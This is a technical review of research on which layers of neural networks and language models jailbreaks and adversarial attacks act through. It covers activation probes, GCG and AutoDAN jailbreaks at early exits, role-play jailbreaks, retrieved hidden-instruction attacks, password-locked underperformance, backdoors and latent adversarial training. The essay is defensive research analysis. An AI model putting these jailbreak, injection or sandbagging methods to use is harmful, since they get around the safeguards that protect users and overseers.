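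In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) also found an early signal, using a method from topology. They treated the last-token activations of many prompts as a cloud of points, gradually increased the distance at which two points count as connected, and recorded when separate clusters merged and when loops appeared and closed. In six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, attacked prompts generally produced more spread-out clouds than clean prompts did. In most of the models, those clouds also had fewer, longer-lasting loops. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of cloud perfectly at every depth, starting with layer 1.

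Each of those clouds contained 4,096 prompts, so the perfect score is for recognising a large batch of attacks, which is much easier than recognising a single attack. On single activations from layer 1 of Mistral-7B, ordinary linear classifiers scored between 87% and 99.5%. Fay and colleagues also studied somewhat different attacks from the others discussed here. In one, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves, and in the other, fine-tuning makes the model underperform unless the prompt contains a password.

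One change did appear in the middle of the network, at around layer 12 of 32 in Mistral-7B. There, the patterns in how individual neurons' activations changed from one layer to the next diverged sharply between clean and attacked prompts. In hidden-instruction attacks, middle-layer activations were more dispersed than for clean prompts whether the model followed the hidden instruction or ignored it, but they were compressed when the model refused. Dispersion therefore distinguishes refusals from the other outcomes, but not successful attacks from ignored ones.

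### Why separability doesn't show cause

High separability at a layer does not show that the layer causes jailbreaks to succeed. The clearest evidence comes from two attacks tested in *GUARD-SLM*. AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 99.5–100% of HarmBench requests in the three models, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which optimises a suffix token by token, succeeded on at most 0.5%. Detection accuracy was nearly identical for both, at 100% in almost every layer, so GCG prompts were highly separable even though they almost never succeeded.

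A probe can detect a jailbreak perfectly from a change that has no effect on whether the model complies. Suppose a jailbreak adds a vector $u$ to the residual stream at some layer. The score of a probe with weights $w$ then changes by $w^\top u$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's tendency to comply with respect to the stream at that layer. For a small change, that tendency changes by about $g^\top u$. Training the probe makes $w^\top u$ large, but it doesn't make $g^\top u$ large. If the direction of $u$ has no effect on later layers, removing $u$ would change nothing. Dai and colleagues found something similar in robot models, where the direction that changed most under attack had very little effect on the action.

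A signal can appear in every layer even if only some layers contribute to it. If attention in the first layer writes information about the jailbreak's style into the residual stream and no later layer cancels it, probes at all 32 layers could be detecting that same information.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compressed each layer's activations to 20 numbers per prompt, trained a classifier on them, and scored layers by how well it separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones. The classifier already separated the two reliably at early depths in all eight models they tested. They call layers with high separability "susceptible", but state that high separability is not evidence that a layer directly causes the jailbreak.

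They then intervened on the model, bypassing for each new prompt every layer whose classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7. They tested 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 benign ones on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety behaviour, so that existing refusals wouldn't obscure the effect.

| What they bypassed | Jailbreaks stopped | Benign prompts answered normally |
|---|---|---|
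| Whole layers | 78 | 94 |
| Attention only | 61 | 92 |

These results have a simpler explanation than a causal role for the chosen layers. The classifiers decide how many layers to skip for each prompt, so jailbreak prompts normally lose more layers than benign ones. Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a successful defence, so a system that detects jailbreaks well and then damages the model would produce much the same table, whichever layers it damaged. Bypassing an equal number of randomly chosen layers on the same prompts would test this, but they don't report such a control. They also give no success rate for the 100 jailbreaks without any bypassing.

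Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked asked the model to play a character with no morals or one that never refuses. Such prompts repeat their instructions throughout the text. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that some attacks spread their influence over several layers without activating any one layer strongly enough to reach the threshold. If so, scoring layers one at a time will tend to miss such attacks.

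### Attacking a model at an early exit

Researchers can also study depth with early exits, which produce the next token from the residual stream after a chosen layer and skip the remaining layers to save computing power. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, which both have 32 layers. They used Balcony, which freezes the original model and trains one extra transformer layer per exit to reproduce the full model's predictions. The extra layer passes its result to the model's usual output step.

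They attacked each exit with GCG. For a harmful request $q$, GCG looks for a suffix $s$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid q \oplus s),$$

where $y^*$ is an agreeable opening to the answer and $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text. They ran 150 steps of optimisation for each of 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, a similar collection. An attack succeeded if HarmBench's automatic judge gave the answer a score above 0.5.

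The table also includes two measures of a model's ability when it is not under attack. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sensible continuation of a short text, and MMLU tests academic knowledge.

| Model | Exit after layer | Success on HarmBench | Success on AdvBench | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 4% | 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 12% | 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
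| Llama-3-8B | 21 | 12% | 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 (full model) | 28% | 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 36% | 46% | 63.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 (full model) | 44% | 54% | 76.0% | 40.9% |

In Llama-3, jailbreak successes across the two collections rise clearly with depth, from 3 to 6, 12 and then 28 out of 100. However, the rate for each collection at each depth is based on only 50 requests, so the gap between 2% and 0% on AdvBench is one request. In Llama-2, the combined successes rise from 41 at exit 15 to 49 in the full model, a difference that chance could easily produce.

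The attack's loss followed the same order, always lowest for the full model and highest at exit 15. For Llama-3 on HarmBench, the full model's final loss was about a third of that at exit 15. The four loss curves for Llama-2 came close together after about 50 steps. Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that Llama-3's vulnerability is concentrated in its later layers, while Llama-2's is spread across its layers.

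The Llama-2 result is fairly strong evidence that an attack on that model doesn't need the last 17 layers, because one can succeed on the first 15 with one extra layer on top. The conclusion about Llama-3 is harder to defend because GCG found a new suffix for every exit, so the four rows describe attacks on four different models that share their early layers. A low success rate at exit 15 shows that this shortened model is hard to jailbreak, but not that an attack on the full model takes effect after layer 15. One could test that by optimising a suffix once on the full model and replaying it at each exit. If the full model complied and exits 15, 18 and 21 all refused, the case for the late layers would be much stronger.

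### Is a shallow exit safer or just less capable?

An attack counts as successful only if the judge recognises the model's answer as harmful, so a model that writes poorly will tend to have a lower attack success rate even if it never refuses. Najmuldeen and Mousavi write that the robustness of Llama-3's shallow exits seems closely tied to how little ability has formed at that depth. But they also say that the low success rates can't be dismissed as the product of a broken model, because the exits keep substantial ability on ordinary benchmarks.

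The jump in attack success between exit 21 and the full model coincides with a jump in one kind of ability. Pooled attack success rose by 16 points over that interval, and HellaSwag, which is at least about continuing text, rose by almost 16, while MMLU didn't improve at all. The MMLU scores seem to support the idea that the shallow exits are safer, because Llama-3 had already reached 61.4% at exit 18, almost the same as the full model, yet attack success there was only 12% and 0%. But answering an MMLU question means choosing one of four options, which requires much less than writing a coherent set of instructions.

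The comparison between models also complicates the claim that Llama-3's early layers are safer. At exit 15, Llama-2 beats Llama-3 on five of the six benchmarks that Najmuldeen and Mousavi used. They argue that the difference must come from the original models because both models' exits had the same training. But that training reproduced the full model better in Llama-2, where exit 15 keeps 83% of the full model's HellaSwag score, than in Llama-3, where it keeps only 66%. Some of the apparent safety of Llama-3's shallow exits may therefore come from how poorly they reproduce the full model.

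Ability can't fully explain how often attacks succeed, though. The full Llama-3 is better than exit 15 of Llama-2 on all six benchmarks, yet attacks succeed on it less often. Something other than an inability to write a usable answer must protect it, whether safety training or resistance to optimised suffixes.

The attack loss has the same weakness as the success rate, because a less capable model tends to assign lower probability to any sentence, even a harmless one. Measuring the loss on harmless openings of similar length would show how much of the gap at exit 15 is specific to jailbreaks.

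Najmuldeen and Mousavi also added each exit's strongest suffix to the benchmark questions to test whether the suffixes reduce the models' general ability. For Llama-3, most scores changed by less than three points at every depth. The main exception to this pattern was Llama-2 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where scores fell by 13 to 19 points. These results make it unlikely that suffixes fail at shallow exits because they damage the model's general ability there, but those exits may still write worse answers with or without a suffix.

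Najmuldeen and Mousavi don't report what the failed attacks produced. If 90 of 100 answers at exit 15 were clear refusals, the shallow model would still be screening out harmful requests, but if 90 were vague or incoherent, it would only be generating poor text. The paper also lacks a useful control, which would test harmless requests that need equally long and detailed answers and mark them with a similar judge. Nor does it report how often each exit complies without a suffix. This rate matters because the exits were trained on Cosmopedia V2, a collection of synthetic educational text that would have given them little practice at reproducing refusals.

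Even if the protection is real, using an early exit as a defence would substantially reduce the model's performance on other tasks. Stopping Llama-3 at layer 21 reduces attack success from 28% to 12%, but it lowers the HellaSwag score from 79.2% to 63.5% and the ARC-Easy score from 77.7% to 61.1%.

### Features that make answers more harmful

Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, changed activations in Gemma-2-2B to see which layers affect harmful output. They used sparse autoencoders to pick groups of features linked to harmful words in the prompt, then strengthened these features in one layer at a time. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

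The score rose in 17.4% of about 10,300 tests on harmful prompts. The effects were concentrated in the second half of the model, in layers 14 to 25 of 26, though one category, non-violent unethical behaviour, also peaked at layer 7. When Das and colleagues used harmless rewrites of the same prompts, the score rose in only 6.0% of tests. They see this as a sign that the features are specific to harmful prompts, but a harmless question also gives a model much less opportunity to write something harmful.

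Their follow-up on a larger model, the 42-layer instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, found a different pattern. They tested only layers 9, 20 and 31. Layers 9 and 20 had more effect than layer 31, but the effects were small, with no more than two or three prompts affected in the largest groups. The smaller model appears to have been the version without instruction tuning, so its late-layer pattern may have little to do with how a safety-trained model refuses.

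The way Das and colleagues chose features could also have favoured some layers. In one of their three methods, they picked the starting features at layer 20 and then used the same feature numbers at every other layer. Separately trained autoencoders don't share a numbering, so feature 500 at layer 20 is generally unrelated to feature 500 at layer 10. This means they chose the starting features for their link to the prompt only at layer 20. With another method, which used new features at each layer, they found effects in some early layers as well as the later ones.

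Some of the features that worked best at layer 23 had labels such as weather forecasts, mathematical symbols and computer graphics code. Das and colleagues say most of the features they inspected are linked to the harm category, but these examples suggest that part of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general. Random changes to activations can also weaken refusal (discussed in "Choosing the layer to perturb during adversarial training"). Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount at each layer would separate the two explanations.

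### Attribution graphs and distributed effects

An attribution graph maps how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built these graphs in Llama-2-7B-chat for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless prompt and a jailbreak attempt. Four of the jailbreak attempts succeeded.

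A measure of how much a jailbreak changed the strongest paths through the graph predicted whether it would succeed, with a correlation of 0.46, while counts of the features it suppressed or newly activated did not. The relationship was much clearer among the 11 prompts that drifted from a harmless topic to a harmful one, where all four successes had values of at least 0.88 and all seven failures had values of 0.67 or below. But the measure works only when the two prompts being compared share parts of their graphs. When Wagle and colleagues tried 500 new pairs on unrelated topics, the measure was exactly zero for every pair, although 42 of the attacks had succeeded.

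Wagle and colleagues also tested causation by switching off the three features that the jailbreak had activated most in each of the four successful attacks. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They interpret this as evidence that jailbreaks distribute their effects over many features, so removing a few isn't enough. That may well be right, but four failed interventions can't distinguish this explanation from two others they note: the most strongly activated features may not have the most effect, and their graphs may miss some of the causal structure.

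The study can't place the effect at a particular depth either, because the graphs cover at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers. "Distributed" here means spread over features within those early layers, so it isn't evidence that the effect is spread evenly across all 32.

In a separate analysis in the same paper, Wagle and colleagues plotted activations from layers 5, 10 and 15 in two dimensions, using 150 prompts of each type. At layer 5, successful jailbreaks lay between the harmless and the harmful requests. By layer 15, they occupied the same region as the harmful ones. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an activation, but if the overlap is real, the model complied even though its layer 15 activations placed the jailbreaks among the harmful requests. This suggests that the jailbreaks interfere with how later layers use the information that a request is harmful,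 rather than making harmful requests look harmless at layer 15.

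## Choosing which layers to retrain

Researchers retrain part of a network to learn which weights a defender should change, because tracing an attack through a finished model doesn't show this. They take a network that has had normal or adversarial training and cut it in two at some depth. They freeze the weights on one side, reset those on the other to random values, and retrain the reset part on clean or attacked images. Then they measure clean and robust accuracy, and repeat with the cut at other depths.

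The experiment needs a control, because resetting and retraining can change a network's accuracy even when the type of training stays the same. The usual control is to retrain the same part the way it was first trained.

### Early modules in convolutional networks

Siddiqui and Breuel used this method in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* on four convolutional networks: VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They divided each network into six modules at the points where it reduces image resolution. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of PGD at 8/255 and tested with 200 steps.

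Adversarially retraining the early modules of a normally trained network gave it most of the available robustness, while retraining only the late ones did not make it robust. Conversely, normally retraining only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. When the boundary of the retrained layers was moved one layer at a time in ResNet-18, the first layer gave the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

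Later modules mattered more on larger images. This was already true on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and on the full ImageNet the third, fourth and fifth modules also had a large effect. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest two reasons: objects cover more of a large image, so the network has to combine information from a wider area, and the early modules contain too few of the parameters to make a network robust on such a large dataset. But for ImageNet they also used only ResNet-50, halved the attack size to 4/255, trained against a single-step attack, and left out the clean images that made up half of each batch on the smaller datasets. Any of these changes could have made the later modules matter more.

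Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. On ImageNet, this would be true only if "early" included most of the network.

They found further support by resetting single layers of a normally trained ResNet-50 without retraining them. Resetting an early layer tended to make the network more robust, even though it had not been trained on attacked images. However, resets usually caused a large loss of clean accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the retraining results because a random early layer scrambles the image, which could disrupt the attack as well as the classification.

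### Why the order of training matters

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, tried the cut at every layer of two networks, a ResNet with 11.2 million parameters and a VGG with 14.7 million. They used CIFAR-10 and attacks of 8/255, with 10 steps of PGD for training and 100 for testing. Full adversarial training raised the ResNet's robust accuracy from 0% to 48.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 94.5% to 84.0%. It raised the VGG's robust accuracy from 0% to 42.5% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.5% to 79.9%.

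The table shows the ResNet's robust accuracy with the cut at three depths. The network has 20 convolutional layers, including three on shortcut connections. "Frozen" layers kept their weights from the first round of training, and "retrained" layers started again from random weights.

| Layers before the cut | Layers after the cut | Cut after layer 5 | Cut after layer 10 | Cut after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
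| Adversarial, retrained | Normal, frozen | 13.6% | 29.8% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, frozen | Normal, retrained | 1.4% | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| Normal, frozen | Adversarial, retrained | 43.1% | 17.5% | Did not learn |
| Normal, retrained | Adversarial, frozen | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The first row repeats Siddiqui and Breuel's main experiment. Adversarially retraining the first 15 layers, which contain about a quarter of the parameters, recovered nearly all the robustness of full adversarial training. Retraining only the first five gave 13.6%, and that network's clean accuracy was 17.0%, too low for a useful classifier.

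When the cut is after layer 5, the last two rows both describe networks with five normally trained layers followed by 15 adversarially trained ones, but one has a robust accuracy of 43.1% and the other 0.2%. In the first network, the later layers were trained second and could adapt to the fragile features they received. In the second, the early layers were trained second, on clean images only, so training didn't penalize fragile features, and the frozen layers above couldn't adapt to them. Whether the first five layers need adversarial training therefore depends on whether the rest of the network can still be trained.

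The later layers can compensate for only a limited number of frozen, normally trained layers. With ten frozen, robust accuracy fell to 17.5%, and with 15 the network didn't learn at all. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation is too large by that depth for the remaining layers to learn from their input. To measure its growth, they divided the size of the change at each layer by the size of the clean activation. This ratio rose sharply through the normally trained network but stayed much lower in the adversarially trained one, and the gap between the two widened fastest in the early layers.

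They conclude that all layers contribute to robustness but early ones contribute most. In the experiments with a cut, this conclusion depends on measuring loss instead of accuracy. In the second row, making the first five layers adversarial reduced the loss on attacked images from 38.1 to 19.8, about halfway to the fully adversarial network's 1.6, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.4 points. The next two groups of five layers added 11 and 17 points, and the remaining layers added 19, so the later layers contributed more to accuracy.

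Bakiskan and colleagues prefer loss to accuracy because accuracy doesn't change when a network becomes less confident in a wrong answer. That is a reasonable point about measurement, but it matters less to a defender. At a loss of 19.8, the network gives the correct label a probability of about three in a billion, so the attack still succeeds.

Bakiskan and colleagues' experiment with single layers is better evidence that early layers matter more. They took an adversarially trained network and retrained one layer on clean images. Retraining the first convolutional layer of the ResNet reduced robust accuracy from 48.4% to 14.1%, while retraining the last reduced it only to 39.2%. In the VGG, robust accuracy was 2.1% after retraining the second layer and 37.3% after retraining the last convolutional layer. The early layers have far fewer parameters, so their larger effect isn't due to size.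 But adversarially retraining one layer of a normal network wasn't enough to make it robust, since robust accuracy never rose above about 10%, which is chance on CIFAR-10. Each experiment was run only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be noise.

### Selecting layers in a vision transformer

The best place to cut a convolutional network is a poor guide to where to cut a transformer. Attention can combine information from the whole image in the first block, and a transformer's blocks are all the same size, so neither of Siddiqui and Breuel's explanations for the ImageNet result carries over directly. The embedding-layer transplant in the image-and-text model FARE suggests that robust training changes the input end of transformers too, but that experiment didn't test which layers a defender should train.

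*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses layers by a score rather than by depth. It aims to reduce overfitting, where an adversarially trained model is much less robust on new images than on its training images. After adversarially training the whole model, it fine-tunes about 5% of the layers and freezes the rest. It chooses again which layers to fine-tune every ten passes through the data.

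Two earlier methods, RiFT and CLAT, also fine-tune selected layers of an adversarially trained network, but they choose those layers by opposite criteria. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) introduced RiFT, which fine-tunes the module that matters least to robustness, aiming to improve performance on ordinary images without making the network less robust. In its experiments, fine-tuning any module improved performance on ordinary images, but only fine-tuning this one preserved robustness. CLAT, from Gopal's group, uses layers' hidden features to identify those that contribute most to vulnerability, then fine-tunes them to make the network more robust.

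Gopal and colleagues give two reasons why these methods don't suit vision transformers. Transformers have more parameters and overfit more easily, so they need stronger regularisation. They also contain several kinds of layer, such as attention, projections and feed-forward networks, whose outputs have different distributions, so it is hard to rank different kinds against each other using a score based on hidden features.

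The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, measured as robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

| Network | Adversarial training only | RiFT | CLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.6% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 57.4% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 48.1% | 44.3% | 46.3% |
| ViT-S | 50.9% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

RiFT and CLAT both made the vision transformers DeiT-Tiny and ViT-S less robust. They also slightly reduced the robustness of the Wide ResNet, so the problem isn't confined to transformers. A small loss is less of a failure for RiFT than for CLAT, because only CLAT is designed to add robustness.

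### Scoring layers by sharpness

SAFER's score comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. If the loss rises steeply around the trained weights, the model is more likely to do worse on new data. Let $w_i$ be the weights of layer $i$ and $L_{adv}$ the loss on attacked images. The sharpness of the layer is the largest increase in loss that a weight change of length $\rho$ or less can cause:

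$$\gamma_i = \max_{\lVert \epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L_{adv}(w_i+\epsilon) - L_{adv}(w_i).$$

Finding this maximum separately for every layer would be slow. For a small change, the increase in loss is approximately $\epsilon^\top \nabla_{w_i} L_{adv}$, which is largest when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient. This gives

$$\gamma_i \approx \rho\,\lVert \nabla_{w_i} L_{adv}\rVert_2 .$$

SAFER ranks layers by the length of their gradient, summed over a batch of attacked images. One backward pass gives the scores for all layers. SAFER then trains the chosen layers with SAM, which moves their weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

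The score depends on how a network scales its weights as well as on overfitting. Attention passes information through the value matrix and then the output matrix. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 doesn't change the function the model computes. But it makes the gradient for the value matrix a tenth as long and the gradient for the output matrix ten times as long, which can change the ranking.

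In DeiT-Tiny, the five highest-scoring layers were usually 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16. Layers 11 and 10 were the top two in every comparison, with batches of 50 to 500 images from both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) lists only 12 blocks for DeiT-Tiny, so these can't be block numbers and probably refer to parts of blocks. If the count starts at the input and each block contributes four weight matrices, layers 8 to 16 are in roughly the second to fifth blocks. If each block contributes only two parts, they are in the fourth to eighth. In either case, the selected layers would be early or middle ones, and anyone who took "layer 11" to mean the eleventh block would probably retrain a part of the model too close to the output.

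### How much the choice of layers contributes

Gopal and colleagues tested SAFER with attacks of size 0.03, just under 8/255. They ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest accuracy. Their table includes a control in which they fine-tuned randomly chosen layers in the same way.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | Adversarial, all layers | 75.5% | 48.1% | 43.6% |
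| DeiT-Tiny | Adversarial with SAM, all layers | 77.1% | 54.5% | 45.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | SAFER, random layers | 79.2% | 65.5% | 45.4% |
| DeiT-Tiny | SAFER, selected layers | 82.4% | 68.5% | 50.1% |
| ViT-S | Adversarial, all layers | 79.6% | 50.9% | 46.4% |
| ViT-S | Adversarial with SAM, all layers | 80.1% | 52.1% | 48.1% |
| ViT-S | SAFER, random layers | 80.2% | 64.4% | 46.2% |
| ViT-S | SAFER, selected layers | 83.4% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

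On DeiT-Tiny, SAFER's choice of layers accounts for little of its gain in robust accuracy against PGD but for most of its smaller gain against AutoAttack. Against PGD, SAFER appears to add 20 points, while retraining random layers adds 17. Against AutoAttack, SAFER adds 6.5 points, and retraining random layers adds fewer than two.

AutoAttack is the better guide here because PGD seems to work poorly on the SAFER models. The SAFER version of DeiT-Tiny correctly classified 68.5% of images when attacked directly with PGD, but only 52.3% when the images came from an AutoAttack on a different model, DeiT-S. For the ordinary adversarially trained DeiT-Tiny, direct PGD was the stronger attack, as expected, with accuracy of 48.1% compared with 50.7% on the transferred images. Gopal and colleagues argue that there is no gradient masking because direct attacks were stronger than transferred ones. When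 both attacks are PGD, this is true for the SAFER version of DeiT-Tiny but not for the SAFER version of ViT-S, whose accuracy was 68.9% under direct attack and between 64.2% and 68.5% on images transferred from three other models. The results for both SAFER models suggest that SAFER makes a model's gradients less useful to PGD.

Under AutoAttack, SAFER still beats adversarial training of all layers with SAM, by five points on DeiT-Tiny and two on ViT-S. Its selected layers also beat random ones, by about five points on DeiT-Tiny, four on ViT-S and nearly eight on Swin-B. This is good evidence that some layers of a vision transformer are better to fine-tune than others, but the random control doesn't compare early blocks with late ones, so the results aren't evidence about depth.

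### Sensitivity to changed weights

SAFER's score measures how much the loss changes when a layer's weights change. Other research on transformers has found this kind of sensitivity to be greatest in the higher layers, which might seem to contradict the claim that early layers matter most.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, studied translation models with six encoder layers, which process the original sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. They used a version of PGD to find the small weight changes that would do the most damage, one layer at a time, and left the input sentences unchanged. The higher layers were less robust in both the encoder and the decoder. In a German-to-English model, changing 100 weights in the last decoder layer, each by at most 0.02, reduced the BLEU translation score from 35.3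 to 0.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that normalisation in later layers partly corrects the effect of a change lower down, while changes in the last decoder layer have no later layers to correct them. The researchers also trained models to withstand changes to their weights. When they attacked the last decoder layer of the German-to-English model, it scored 0.8 after training against changes to all layers and 22.5 after training against changes to that layer alone. Training against changes to the last decoder layer alone gave no protection when they changed weights throughout the model.

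Sensitivity to weight changes is a different property from sensitivity to input changes. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. For a small change to the weights or to the layer's input, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{weights}} \approx g^\top (\Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{input}} \approx g^\top W\,(\Delta x).$$

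Changing a layer's weights $W$ affects its output more when the input $x$ is large, and changing the input has more effect when the weights are large. For example, a layer with one weight of 0.1 and an input of 10 has an output of 1. Increasing the weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.1, but increasing the input by 0.01 raises it by only 0.001. If the weight is 10 and the input is 0.1, the output is still 1, but the same change to the input has 100 times the effect of the change to the weight.

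Attacks on the input and attacks on the weights also affect a layer differently. An attacker who can change only the input affects the last layer through all the layers before it, and can choose a different perturbation for every example. Changing a weight in the last layer bypasses the earlier layers, and the altered weight is used for every input. The last decoder layer can therefore be the most vulnerable to corrupted weights even if an early layer is the best place to stop an attack on the input. Zhang and colleagues' results are useful for protecting a model against damaged or compressed weights, but they don't show where adversarial inputs cause harm.

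SAFER's score measures how much a small update to a layer's weights can change the loss on attacked images. This is useful for deciding which layers to train, but even when a layer scores high, the attack may do its damage in another.

### How to choose layers for retraining

If the model has had no adversarial training, it's best to train all the layers first. Gopal and colleagues found that using SAFER from the start gave competitive results but converged much more slowly. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, adversarially retraining half of the layers recovered well under two thirds of the robustness of full adversarial training. Retraining only a few layers makes more sense once the whole model is fairly robust and further training mainly causes overfitting.

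If a robust model needs to learn a new task, RiFT's approach of fine-tuning only the layers that matter least to robustness is a better starting point. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides related evidence for language models. It found that fine-tuning only certain "critical" layers reduced the loss on new material almost as quickly as fine-tuning the whole model. Freezing the same layers made it harder to backdoor the model by training it on poisoned data so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. The layers that learn a new task fastest may therefore also learn harmful behaviour fastest. Backdoors enter through the training data, though, so this is weak evidence about jailbreaks or other attacks on the input.

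To compare layers in a 12-layer vision transformer, a researcher could adversarially train the whole model, save it, and then fine-tune separate copies for the same number of steps:

- layers 1 and 2 only
- layers 6 and 7 only
- layers 11 and 12 only
- the two layers with the highest sharpness scores
- two random layers, with several different draws
- all 12 layers

Each of the first five options trains the same number of parameters, so none has an advantage in size. All the copies should use the same optimiser, because otherwise a benefit of SAM could look like a benefit of the chosen layers. The researcher should pick the winner on a validation set, using AutoAttack and clean accuracy, and then test it on new images. (Training can also perturb activations inside the model, which involves a separate choice of layer.)

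If retraining the high-scoring layers works better than retraining random ones but no better than retraining layers 1 and 2, the score is unnecessary, and it's simpler to retrain the first two layers. If no pair does better than continuing to train all 12 layers, selective retraining may still save computing time, but it doesn't make the model more robust than training every layer does.

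## Choosing the layer to perturb during adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input, whereas latent adversarial training perturbs the activations at an internal layer. The choice of which layer to perturb is separate from the choice of which layers to retrain, because a researcher can perturb one layer and still update the weights of all of them. In 2019, Liu and colleagues found that perturbing the shallow layers was enough in convolutional networks. Language-model researchers have since favoured the last layer in BERT, four layers spread through Llama-2, and a single early layer in several other decoders.

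### The objective and one training step

Split a model after layer $l$. Let $f$ be the part up to and including that layer, $g$ the rest, and $\theta$ the weights of both. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(g(f(x)),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

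The first term is the loss on clean text. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the loss under the worst perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ at layer $l$.

Each training step runs a batch of clean text up to layer $l$ and stores the activations. PGD then searches for $\delta$ as it would for an input perturbation, but changes the stored activations instead. He et al. use eight steps of length $\varepsilon/5$. The optimiser then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights to lower both losses. The search starts again for the next batch.

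For chatbots, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attacker a specific aim. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely,

$$\min_{\delta} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big),$$

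while the weight update makes the refusal more likely under that perturbation. The perturbation covers only the prompt's positions, since the two answers contain different tokens. An untargeted attacker, who only tries to make the refusal less likely, produced models that were about as robust to some attacks and much less robust to others.

### What changes with depth

Perturbing a later layer reduces the compute needed for training because PGD has to run only the layers above the perturbation. In a 32-layer model, eight PGD steps at layer 4 take $8 \times 28 = 224$ forward and backward passes through single layers, while eight steps at layer 28 take 32. The weight update adds 64 in either case because it goes through all 32 layers twice, once for the clean loss and once for the perturbed loss. Moving the perturbation from layer 4 to layer 28 therefore cuts the total from 288 to 96.

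The choice of layer also determines which attacks the training covers. Suppose an attack on the text changes the activations after layer $l$ by $\Delta_l$. The inner maximum includes this change if $\Delta_l$ is no longer than $\varepsilon$ and lies within the positions that PGD may perturb. If the layers amplify the attack from length 0.5 at layer 4 to length 6 at layer 20, then training at layer 20 needs $\varepsilon = 6$ to cover it. A region that large also contains many activations that no text could produce, and the model has to learn to withstand those as well.

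Training at layer 20 also gives the first 20 layers only clean text to process, so they get no practice at suppressing a perturbation. They can still adapt by producing activations that are easier for the later layers to classify. The extreme case is a perturbation just before a linear classifier with two classes. If $h$ is the final vector, $w$ the classifier's weights and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, then the worst perturbation lowers the score for the correct class from $y\,w^\top h$ to

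$$y\,w^\top h - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

The formula gives the answer directly, so PGD isn't necessary here. Training pushes the two classes further apart in the final representation. This helps against attacks on the text only if it increases that distance more than it increases the change an attack can cause.

Adversarial suffixes are a harder case because they add positions that the clean prompt doesn't have. He et al. perturb the last 20 tokens of the clean text instead. This worked well on film reviews of at least 100 tokens but badly on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with prompts of 12–20 tokens, where a ten-token suffix is a large part of the input. GCG attacks succeeded on 92% of these prompts against an undefended Pythia-1.4B, and latent adversarial training reduced this only to 88%. R2D2, which trains on the actual text of GCG attacks, reduced it to 4%. However, on film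 reviews, R2D2 took about 22 times as much computation per step as latent adversarial training for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Intrinsic dimension as a guide

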